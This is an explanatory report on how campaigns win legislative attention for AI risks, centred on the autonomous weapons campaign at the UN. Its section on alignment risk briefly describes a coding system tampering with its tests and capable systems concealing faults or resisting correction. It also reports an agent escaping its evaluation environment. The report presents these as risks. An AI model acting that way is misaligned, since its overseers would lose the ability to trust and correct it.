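# How advocacy campaigns turn technical AI risk concerns into legislative attention

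## What legislative attention is and how an issue gets it

Legislative attention is the time and resources that a legislature spends on an issue. It includes mentions in debate, hearings, briefings, bills and votes. No legislature has enough time and resources to address every issue. Political scientists who study agenda-setting ask why some problems receive attention while equally important ones wait for decades.

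Since 2012, four campaigns have competed for legislative attention to technical concerns about AI. The oldest concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Another concerns facial recognition, chiefly its use by police, and another concerns deepfakes, which are realistic images, voices and videos made with AI. The most recent asks governments to guard against the most capable AI systems escaping human control. Each campaign had to turn specialists' measurements or forecasts into a claim that a politician with no technical training would spend time on.

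### Five outcomes

Campaigners and journalists may report any of the following as a success, although the effects differ greatly:

1. A mention or a hearing. A member raises the issue in debate, or a committee calls witnesses. Nobody's legal duties change.
2. A bill. A single member can usually introduce one, and most bills go no further.
3. A vote in a chamber. A majority of one house takes a position on the record, but the other house or a veto can still stop the bill.
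4. A binding law. Companies, agencies or individuals now have a duty, usually with a penalty for breaking it.
5. Enforcement. A regulator, prosecutor or court applies the law to somebody who broke it.

Treaty conferences have rough equivalents: a meeting on the subject, a draft text, a recorded vote, a treaty in force, and action against states that violate it. This report uses these five outcomes as a scale to judge all four campaigns.

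Legislators introduce far more AI bills than they enact. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, an annual review by a firm that tracks state legislation, American state lawmakers introduced 1,208 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted 144 of them. In 2024, they introduced 634 and enacted 99. Bills nearly doubled while laws rose by less than half, so the share that became law fell from about 16% to 12%. Measuring a campaign only by the number of bills introduced would therefore overstate its success.

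The totals are uncertain. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, count roughly 100 new state laws in 2025, in 38 states. For 2024, MultiState's count is the lower one, with 99 state laws against 131 in *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI. Presumably the counters define an AI law differently. The trend is clearer for the lowest level of attention, as the same chapter records rising mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across some 75 countries. It also notes that proposals in the US Congress have multiplied but few have passed.

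A law still has to be implemented after it passes. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats implementation as a separate phase with its own obstacles, and notes a frequent gap between the policy a government adopts and the results it gets.

### How issues rise

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published one of the most widely used accounts of how issues get legislative attention. He described three largely independent streams in government. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to believe need action. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and changes in the public mood. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide briefly, in what Kingdon called a policy window.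 Usually a policy entrepreneur has to connect them, by putting time and money into attaching a favoured solution to a problem that has become urgent.

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, interpret the American Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 this way. Congress passed the Act when crime was rising, disorder had swept many cities, and the Johnson administration was starting federal grant programmes for crime prevention. Between 1969 and 1972, federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms.

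Kingdon's streams framework is better for describing policy change than for predicting it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, and they repeat an older complaint that its users use the same terms but define them differently. Once a law has passed, almost any earlier event can look like the opening of a window. Kingdon also wrote mainly about how issues reach the agenda. Later theorists, whose work Signé reviews, distinguish an agenda window, in which a problem meets a proposal, from a decision window, in which party numbers and veto powers help determine whether the proposal becomes law. A campaign can get through the agenda window but fail at the decision window, which is one reason hearings and bills far outnumber laws.

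Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, looked more closely at focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and political attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his fuller 1997 definition. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time. For example, the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

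School shootings, the standard counterexample, repeatedly draw intense attention but seldom change the law, because rival sides fill the debate with their own versions of the problem and its remedy. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much power an event will have. Much depends on whether its causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use it. According to Birkland, the event helps those groups make more effective arguments.

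Slow-moving dangers that specialists foresee tend to reach the legislative agenda as statistics accumulate, rather than through a focusing event. To test whether the Covid-19 pandemic was a focusing event, DeLeo and colleagues counted entries on infectious diseases in the Congressional Record, the transcript of what members say on the floor, and stories on the same subject in the *New York Times*, from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic had a profound effect on both counts. But it didn't meet the definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected something like it and because it unfolded over months and wasn't confined to one place. By early 2021, governments had also learned little from it that they could apply to similar hazards. Even an enormous problem can take up a legislature's time without leading it to prepare for the next one.

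Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes sharply. They explain this pattern by a subject's public image and its venue, meaning the body that a campaign asks to act, such as a city council, a state or national legislature, a court or a treaty conference. While the public views a technology favorably, a small circle of specialists and companies with a stake in it can keep decisions about it inside one friendly venue.

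The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had exclusive jurisdiction over every bill on civilian or military nuclear power from 1946 to 1977. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that in 1955 Americans believed atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, they thought it was dangerous. Once opponents had replaced nuclear power's image of progress with one of danger, the closed circle that controlled nuclear policy began to collapse.

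Campaigners whose demand fails in one venue may succeed in another. When a problem stalls in Congress, states can still act on it, and vice versa. Changing venues usually means changing the argument too, because different venues can accept different definitions of the same issue at the same time. The theory grew out of American cases, and the American federal system offers an unusually large number of venues.

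In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied campaigns by activists who work together across borders. They found that these networks did best with certain kinds of issue, above all bodily harm to vulnerable, identifiable people where a short, clear causal chain shows who is responsible. For example, in the boycott of the food company Nestlé, which began in 1977, activists blamed the company's marketing for the illness of babies fed formula that their mothers had mixed with unsafe water. The finding rests on case studies rather than a sample of all campaigns, so it describes a tendency. It is still the account most relevant to AI, because it concerns what kind of harm a campaign has to show.

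### Frame, ask and messenger

Besides a venue, a campaign has to choose a frame, an ask and a messenger.

A frame is the way a campaign describes a problem, including what the harm is, who causes it and what the remedy should be. In 1957 the US Department of Agriculture presented pesticides as the means to eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed nearly the entire South from the air. Twenty years later, Baumgartner and Jones write, the public linked pesticides with cancer and toxic waste. This new frame supported restrictions rather than more spraying.

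A frame that works with the public may not work with legislators. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress only when people were discussing the economic side of AI. Discussion of its ethics did not lead attention in Congress, although members were growing more interested in ethics for their own reasons. If that holds generally, a campaign about an ethical or technical danger cannot count on public concern to get legislators' attention.

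The ask is the specific action a campaign requests, such as a ban, a moratorium (a temporary halt), a duty to take material down, or a duty to report. Agreement about the problem does not settle what the ask should be. Baumgartner and Jones observe that nobody respectable defends drug abuse or child abuse, yet policies on them range from education and treatment to criminal punishment.

The messenger is the person or group who puts the claim to lawmakers, such as a scientist, a victim, an employee or a campaigner. Some messengers only press for recognition of a problem and leave the remedy to others. Signé calls them "problem brokers", a term from the scholar Åsa Knaggård, who holds that their success depends on persistence, access to policymakers and credibility. Scientists often prefer this role. Its drawback is that a credible witness who proposes no remedy gives a committee a reason to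 hold a hearing but nothing to vote on. Experiments on legislators test some of these choices directly, but most of the evidence comes from the campaigns.

### Why alignment risk is a hard case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later, so a law that named particular systems would soon be out of date.

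Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, in the worst case beyond human control. It arises because developers train a model on examples and reward outputs that score well, rather than writing its goals into it directly. The model may therefore learn behavior that fits the scoring better than it fits what the developers intended. For example, a coding system rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. A programmer who notices can fix this. The worry is that far more capable systems, acting for long periods with access to money and computers, could conceal such faults or resist correction.

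Almost none of this matches Keck and Sikkink's pattern. The worst harm lies in the future, so no victims can testify about it, whereas people arrested on a false facial match or depicted in a sexual deepfake can testify about theirs. The causal chain is also long. A company has to train a system with the wrong goals, its tests have to miss the fault, somebody has to give the system enough access to do damage, and the people in charge then have to fail to stop it. Specialists argue about every link. Nobody needs to intend harm at any point, so the campaign has no obvious culprit.

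Harm on that scale fits Birkland's definition only partly, because it would not stay within one area or community. But an event can qualify merely by revealing the possibility of future harm, so a near miss might count. One candidate occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its test environment and intruded into several outside systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

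An issue that fits poorly can still succeed. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The causal chain was long, running from spray cans and refrigerators through the upper atmosphere to skin cancer, and much of the harm was still in the future. But by then scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and campaigners could show ministers a picture of it.

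### Did the campaign cause the law?

Campaigners naturally take credit when a law follows their campaign, but the law may have had other causes. This problem of attribution is hard to solve, and the crime law of 1968 is an example. Baumgartner and colleagues tracked press coverage of crime, the proportion of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it. The three began to move together at about the time Congress acted. Each reinforced the others, and the researchers concluded that nobody could say which was the primary cause. If a group that had lobbied for the act had claimed full credit, no one could have used those figures to refute it.

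The simplest evidence of how much a campaign contributed to a law is the dates of the law's drafts. If a text existed before a campaign began, the campaign did not originate it, though it may have saved it from failure. Congress was deadlocked over the Oil Pollution Act before the spill, so the earlier legislative work deserves some of the credit usually given to the spill. Wording can also show a campaign's influence. If a statute repeats sentences from a campaign's model bill, the drafters evidently used that bill, but this does not explain why a majority voted for the statute.

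Lawmakers also explain in floor speeches, committee reports and interviews why they took up an issue. These statements are the closest thing to direct evidence of motive, but they need to be read cautiously because a member has a strong incentive to cite a grieving parent rather than a donor or a poll.

The strongest test of whether a campaign made a difference is to compare similar places, one with a campaign and one without. If both passed similar laws at about the same time, the campaign probably made little difference. Good pairs are hard to find, and neighbours influence one another. In their review of research on disasters, DeLeo and colleagues note that the accumulated experience of nearby jurisdictions may affect whether a government changes its policy. A campaign in one state can therefore help to produce a law in the next, even without lobbying there. Someone who simply compared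 the two states would then wrongly conclude that the campaign had made little difference.

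## Autonomous weapons reach the United Nations agenda, 2009–2017

The campaign against autonomous weapons began with academics. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no experience of advocacy, started asking governments to agree on a code of conduct for such weapons. Two years later he and three fellow academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They wanted the backing of the organisations that had won earlier weapons bans. *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) reports that Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both declined at first, dismissing the issue as "too science-fiction". As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation (NGO) had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda.

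In September 2011 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech on new technology and the laws of war. In March 2012 Article 36, a small British NGO, was the first to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch followed on 19 November with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. In the accompanying release, *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012), the organisation asked governments to ban the weapons before anyone had built them.

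That autumn a group of NGOs formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Hunt (2019), in *Campaigner's Kit*, the campaign's handbook, dates the founding to October 2012 and counts ICRAC among the seven founders. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen place the founding meeting in New York on 17 November, leave ICRAC off the list, and write that Human Rights Watch invited Sharkey to join afterwards. The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, when a "friendly" robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square.

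The United Nations took up the subject almost at once. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial killings, presented the Human Rights Council with objections to the weapons and called for national moratoria. In November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The experts met in Geneva in May 2014.

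The campaign secured a meeting, the lowest of the five outcomes, within a year of its launch in London. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, wrote that the subject had climbed the CCW's agenda with unprecedented speed. By then the campaign had more than 61 member groups in 26 countries, and 14 states had called for a ban. No government vigorously defended building the weapons, though Britain said in 2015 that existing law was sufficient, and Israel and the United States argued that the weapons might have benefits. It probably helped that no army yet depended on them. Sauer also warned that the CCW had a reputation as a place where "good ideas go to die a slow death".

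### Why established organisations took it up

Autonomous weapons were a poor issue to choose by Keck and Sikkink's criteria. Nobody had used them yet, so there were no victims. Laura Boillot, who had helped run the campaign against cluster bombs, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that earlier campaigns had relied heavily on victims' accounts and that "we can't do that with killer robots". No government had offered to sponsor a treaty, as Canada had for landmines. Campaigns against nuclear weapons and against explosives in populated areas were already competing for the same money and staff.

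In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked why campaigners had secured bans on some weapons while ignoring at least as many comparable ones. Autonomous weapons were among those ignored, with no measurable prominence among disarmament groups in 2009. Carpenter concluded that an issue's fate depends heavily on whether the few organisations at the centre of the network adopt it. In disarmament, these were Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Smaller groups follow once they commit to an issue, which usually makes no progress if they decline.

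For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues then ran focus groups asking people who worked in human security organisations how they choose issues. The participants named five kinds of influence: the person proposing the issue, the organisation considering it, the political context, the issue itself, and relations within the network. When they judged specific candidate issues, they talked mostly about the last two. The researchers concluded that relations within the network also shape how its members see an issue's merits. If so, the objection that autonomous weapons were "too science-fiction" partly reflected who was raising the issue.

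Autonomous weapons then became a test of the theory. *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter's own summary in World Politics Review, says other advocacy groups virtually ignored the roboticists' calls for a ban until Human Rights Watch published its report.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen studied the same events and put more weight on individual staff and their careers. They compared six disarmament campaigns from 1992 onwards. They mapped each coalition by counting the links between its members' websites to find which organisations were most central. They then interviewed campaigners and traced their careers through sources such as LinkedIn profiles. The same few people appeared in campaign after campaign. Mary Wareham, for example, helped to coordinate the landmine campaign, worked on cluster bombs and small arms at Oxfam, and later coordinated the killer robots campaign from Human Rights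 Watch. Of the eight organisations on that campaign's first steering committee, seven had been closely involved in the landmine campaign, or their leaders had. Several of the organisations had never worked on autonomous weapons.

On this account, the organisations were competing to control the issue. Wareham told the researchers that a memo mentioning autonomous weapons circulated inside Human Rights Watch for about a year "with no particular urgency". Human Rights Watch began work on its report soon after Article 36 called for a ban. Whoever moved early could define the problem, and a humanitarian ban suited campaigners who had already won two such bans. Regulation would have involved technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, a subject the roboticists knew better.

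Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen weaken one part of Carpenter's account. Carpenter treats Kellenberger's speech as a signal that the issue was legitimate, but Kellenberger also asked the audience to consider whether such weapons might spare civilians. The order of events in 2012 also suggests that a small group prompted a large one to act.

Their evidence about motive is weaker. People who move from one weapons campaign to the next may be advancing their careers or may believe in disarmament, and their job histories don't show which. The theory is also rather flexible about timing. It predicts new campaigns when old ones end and release staff, yet this one began while two others were running, and the researchers attribute that to competition. Because all six cases are campaigns that started, the study is less informative than Carpenter's about issues that never found a sponsor.

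The two accounts are more compatible than either suggests. Article 36 made its call in March 2012, but no coalition formed until Human Rights Watch joined in the autumn. A personal network may explain how the idea got inside Human Rights Watch, while the organisation's standing explains why governments and journalists then took notice. Both accounts imply that, for a scientist with a warning, finding a sponsor with campaigning experience matters as much as the evidence, though the scientist may then lose control of the message.

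### The four frames

Before 2012, critics of autonomous weapons made many arguments at once, and often confused the weapons with remotely piloted drones. On the day *Losing Humanity* appeared, Carpenter observed on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Human Rights Watch had narrowed the case to protecting civilians, the argument most likely to interest humanitarian lawyers and militaries.

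This first frame rests on the principle of distinction, a rule of international humanitarian law that forbids attacks on civilians and bans weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Bonnie Docherty and Matthew Griechen of the Harvard clinic set out the reasoning in the campaign's handbook. Fighters often wear no uniform, so a soldier has to judge intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, and machines are worse at this than people. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. That judgment depends on context, and no programmer can foresee every situation.

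The second frame is accountability, because an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon might leave nobody to punish. A crime requires a guilty state of mind, which a machine lacks. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it, and few commanders could foresee what an autonomous weapon would do. Suing the manufacturer is also hard, because American law protects weapons makers that follow government specifications, and a victim in a distant war zone could rarely afford the case.

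The third frame is human dignity. Heyns argued to the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a machine that cannot understand the value of a life should not decide to end one, however accurate it is.

Article 36 added the fourth, "meaningful human control", at the end of that year. The phrase describes what the campaign wants to keep rather than what it wants to ban. Sauer contrasts "meaningful" with the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment" and so allowed that the appropriate level might sometimes be none. Control is not meaningful if the operator mindlessly presses a button whenever a screen prompts it. The operator needs enough information about the target, enough control over the weapon, and the ability to assess its effects. Diplomats in Geneva soon repeated the phrase "almost mantra-like", according to Sauer. Its vagueness surely helped,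 since a government could endorse human control without accepting a ban or saying how much control it meant.

### Can a frame expire?

Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, argue that the campaign was wrong to lead with the objection that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That objection disappears once the weapons can. They thought such progress unlikely but possible, and noted that opponents of a ban already relied on the prospect. Even without better technology, the objection invites compromises short of a ban, such as permitting the weapons on the high seas, where there are few civilians. It also implies that machines may kill soldiers freely.

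The dignity frame avoids these problems because an autonomous weapon reduces its victim, civilian or soldier, to a data point no matter how accurate the weapon is. Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to keep the legal arguments but lead with dignity.

A reader had raised much the same worry in a 2012 comment on Carpenter's post, warning that the civilian frame would get the campaign stuck in debates about the limits of AI and produce codes of ethics instead of a treaty. Carpenter replied that campaigners often choose the part of an argument most likely to persuade a particular audience, and that an organisation's mandate also limits its choice.

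In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous weapons, but CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes the refusal as lasting only until the company could ensure that the weapons would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. Even so, campaigners still argue from the risk to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that civilians face grave danger.

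Critics object that dignity has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer answer that the laws of war already depend on vague concepts, such as "civilian" and "unnecessary suffering". Other critics say that the outcome for the victim is the same whether a person or a machine decides to kill. Defenders of the dignity argument reply that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society whose soldiers no longer bear the burden of killing may lose its moral restraint. The point about society is more convincing than the point about the victim, because artillery also kills people whom no one has individually considered, and defenders must explain why software is worse.

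There is also the practical objection that the CCW deals with humanitarian law, in which dignity has a smaller place. Rosert and Sauer conceded this but expected the issue to move to another venue, where dignity would count for more. They also cited polls in which 55% of Americans and 71% of Germans opposed such weapons or handing control of weapons to AI. The polls show opposition, but not that dignity persuades more people than civilian deaths do.

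The most serious difficulty with the dignity argument is that autonomous weapons might save lives. Supporters of these weapons argue that a machine has no fear or instinct for self-preservation, so it could hold its fire for longer than a frightened soldier. If that proved true, a ban based on dignity would forbid a weapon that killed fewer civilians. The argument's main advantage for campaigners is that technical progress doesn't weaken it, but anyone who judges weapons by their results will reject it for that reason.

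### The scientists' letter

In July 2015 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had helped organise the letter. The signatories, whose field would supply the technology, argued on security grounds. They warned against a military AI arms race and asked for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

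Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others among the signatories by the next day. They included 14 current and past presidents of professional bodies. More than 3,000 researchers had signed by the following year, and Sauer credits the letter with much of the media attention the subject received. The letter showed that concern extended well beyond ICRAC's small circle, but the weapons were already on the UN agenda, as the CCW's experts had first met more than a year earlier.

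The publicity also drew critics. According to Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, Evan Ackerman of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* argued that armed robots could not be stopped and asked whether they might fight better than people, with fewer casualties. The philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "misguided" and "reckless". Walsh replied in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that he welcomed the argument but disagreed profoundly.

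### "Slaughterbots"

For the CCW's November 2017 meeting, the Future of Life Institute produced a seven-minute fictional film, "Slaughterbots." It opens with a company executive demonstrating a palm-sized drone that carries three grams of explosive, uses facial recognition to find its target, and punches a hole in a mannequin's forehead. Swarms of the drones then kill American lawmakers and political activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and appeals to viewers to help stop such weapons. The film supplied invented victims and a simple invented causal chain, both of which the campaign had lacked.

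The film *Slaughterbots* drew over 2 million views and dozens of news stories in about a month, according to *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive, thought the film was excellent propaganda but a very poor argument. The UN meeting ended inconclusively.

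Scharre accepted that the drones were feasible but, as quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), disputed four assumptions about people and institutions: that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. Armed forces were already working on ways to jam or shoot down small drones, and Scharre suggested that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. A treaty would not help much against terrorists either, because they could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Robert Marks, an engineer writing for Mind Matters, added that only honourable parties abide by treaties.

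Russell and three colleagues replied point by point in *IEEE Spectrum*. Their main concern was that weapons needing no individual supervision would allow a few people to launch a vast number at once. That would require mass production, which a treaty could restrict even if it could not stop a hobbyist from building one. In a response (CNAS, 2018), Scharre observed that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible, and that their disagreement was as much about politics and institutions as about engineering.

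Others found the threat more plausible than Scharre did. A commentator at Lawfare, a site on national security law, estimated that the drone's computer, sensors and communications would fit in a package the size of a sugar cube. By May 2018, Scharre (2018) had noted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that several non-state groups had launched saturation attacks with drones within a few weeks. Choussat (2026) argues that most of the technology in the film now exists.

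## Broad support and no treaty on autonomous weapons, 2018–2026

Because the CCW decides by consensus, its delegates don't vote. The chair proposes a text and asks whether anyone objects, and if a single delegation does, the text fails or the chair weakens it. A government that opposes a treaty therefore doesn't need allies or good arguments. Supporters often weaken their drafts in advance to avoid objections, so decisions tend to settle at whatever the most reluctant military power will accept.

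Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years on these terms. The CCW's members replaced their informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017, but they told it only to discuss the subject and report back. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The CCW holds a review conference every five years, where members can set a new direction. At the sixth, in December 2021, dozens of governments wanted to open treaty negotiations, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that resisted. The conference instead gave the experts ten more days of talks.

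### The General Assembly votes

Supporters then went to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres, who had already called for a treaty by 2026, to collect governments' views. A second resolution passed in 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and set up consultations in New York that were open to states outside the CCW. In 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States had supported the first two resolutions but voted against this one, as did Russia. The campaign, by then called Stop Killer Robots, reported in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that 163 states supported the 2026 resolution.

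These majorities meant less than their size suggests, because Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding and a government could vote for more talks without accepting any limit on its own weapons. The votes did show that few governments were prepared to openly oppose addressing the subject.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The next chance for a negotiating mandate came in Geneva in November 2026. Shortly before, the United States circulated a working paper proposing five more years of expert work towards a nonbinding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the American case that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that governments can adopt and update nonbinding rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratified it. The United States also argued that autonomous functions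 can reduce the risk to civilians, the argument Rosert and Sauer had expected opponents to use against a campaign built on civilian deaths.

Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law was enough, while Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The conference overran by a day and ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the legal news service Jurist. Instead, the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide only afterward whether it becomes a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework.

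The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the result as diluted. More than thirteen years after the campaign's launch in London, the experts have a text to write and a deadline, which is more than earlier conferences gave them. The United States did not get the five years it wanted or a promise that the instrument would be nonbinding. But the CCW will also decide the legal form by consensus, so a government that dislikes the draft can take part for two years and object at the end.

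### Why the counts of supporters differ

Halfway through the conference, the campaign announced its tally in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Edwards reports that the campaign counted 130 supporters worldwide. The figures can both be right, because the CCW has only 128 parties and the 130 must include countries outside it, which have no say in its decisions. The figure of 98 comes from the conference itself and presumably reflects the positions governments took there.

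The count also depends on how support is defined. Jurist describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are merely open to negotiating one. Fewer states, just over 70, had said they were ready to move to negotiations. By the campaign's own account, only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument. They included the United States, Russia and Israel, and under the consensus rule any one of them could have blocked it.

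### The comparison with lasers and landmines

The CCW's consensus rule cannot fully explain the lack of a treaty, because the CCW has banned a weapon before. In October 1995 it adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had brought them into regular use. Two years later, governments banned anti-personnel landmines in a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. Rosert and Sauer compared the campaigns for both bans with the campaign on autonomous weapons as it stood in 2020.

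| Factor | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | A device with one distinctive effect | A familiar device in wide use | A function that almost any weapon could acquire |
| Visible harm | Permanent blindness, which anyone can imagine | Photographs of survivors, and hospital data on lost limbs | No characteristic injury and no iconic picture |
| Legal argument | Unnecessary suffering of soldiers | Failure to spare civilians | Loss of human control, which no treaty yet forbids |
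| Military value | Armies could keep lasers for other purposes | Studies found little effect on the outcome of wars | Speed, fewer personnel and no radio link to jam |
| Campaign method | Expert meetings and quiet persuasion | A mass coalition that shamed governments publicly | Expert briefings, open letters and online campaigning |
| Leading governments | Sweden, Switzerland and France | Canada, with Belgium and others | No comparable leader by 2020 |
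| Venue | The CCW | The CCW, then a separate conference | The CCW |

The laser case is more instructive because the weapon was still largely hypothetical and the venue was the same. In the 1970s diplomats had classed lasers as "future weapons" and given priority to napalm, which was already injuring people. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the medical, technical, psychological and legal aspects of blinding. It did not try to mobilise the public. The United States moved from opposing a ban to leading support for one, and adopted a national policy against using the weapons. American negotiators also got the narrower text they wanted, which covers weapons designed to blind but not lasers that blind by accident.

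That protocol required the armed forces to give up only one use of the laser. They kept range-finding, target-marking and communications. They would give up much more under a rule against selecting and attacking targets without human control, because speed and independence from a radio link are the main reasons for wanting autonomy.

Both earlier campaigns succeeded, so the comparison includes no failed ban that could show which of these factors was decisive, and Rosert and Sauer did not claim to rank them. They concluded that the campaign against autonomous weapons was sound in its coalition-building and expert work but had wrongly copied its predecessors' message, kind of treaty and plan for leaving the CCW. They wanted campaigners to lead with the argument about human dignity and to ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons.

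### Did the name "killer robots" backfire?

Campaigns for weapons bans usually try to stigmatise the weapon, so that even governments outside the treaty are embarrassed to use it. The short phrase "killer robots" does this, and journalists like it. Rosert and Sauer thought the phrase also hurt the campaign, because news stories routinely came with a picture of the Terminator, which made the weapons look like science fiction. Governments opposed to a ban could then dismiss the talks as premature.

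A stigma also needs a clear boundary. Landmines are easy to identify, but autonomy comes in degrees, can vary by task, and may be invisible from outside. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator. If a slogan seems to apply to those guns too, a navy that might have accepted rules on human control has a reason to oppose the whole effort.

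The campaign can reasonably reply that it had already moved towards a positive duty of human control in a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty, and that it no longer asks for the same rule for every weapon. Human Rights Watch, as Edwards summarises its 2025 position, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. About 30 states backed a ban in 2020, and 130 later supported a binding instrument of some kind. The later figure reflects a looser commitment, but the growth is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the campaign's slogan put governments off.

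The United States' argument in 2026 also counts against the backfire theory. Its working paper cited the practice of states already using autonomy as evidence that the technology can help them obey the law, rather than treating autonomous weapons as fantasy. The name may have slowed the campaign while the weapons were hypothetical, but it is a poor explanation for the opposition of governments that now want to use them. The campaign probably had its best opportunity in the early years, when armies had little invested, but the subject was also easiest to dismiss then.

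### Leaving the CCW

The landmine campaign faced a similar deadlock. After the CCW produced only weak restrictions, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. Only states that endorsed a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The treaty was ready in 14 months. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, although only 25 states had backed the declaration that preceded it.

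In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against following them, because the ban had too few supporters and no influential government prepared to lead. They noted that researchers estimate a new norm starts to spread by itself once about a third of all states, or roughly 64, support it. The numbers have since improved. More than 70 countries now say they are ready to negotiate, and seven governments from Europe, Latin America and the Pacific led in Geneva. In a statement to Edwards before the conference ended, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute urged governments to use every mechanism "both within and beyond" the CCW process.

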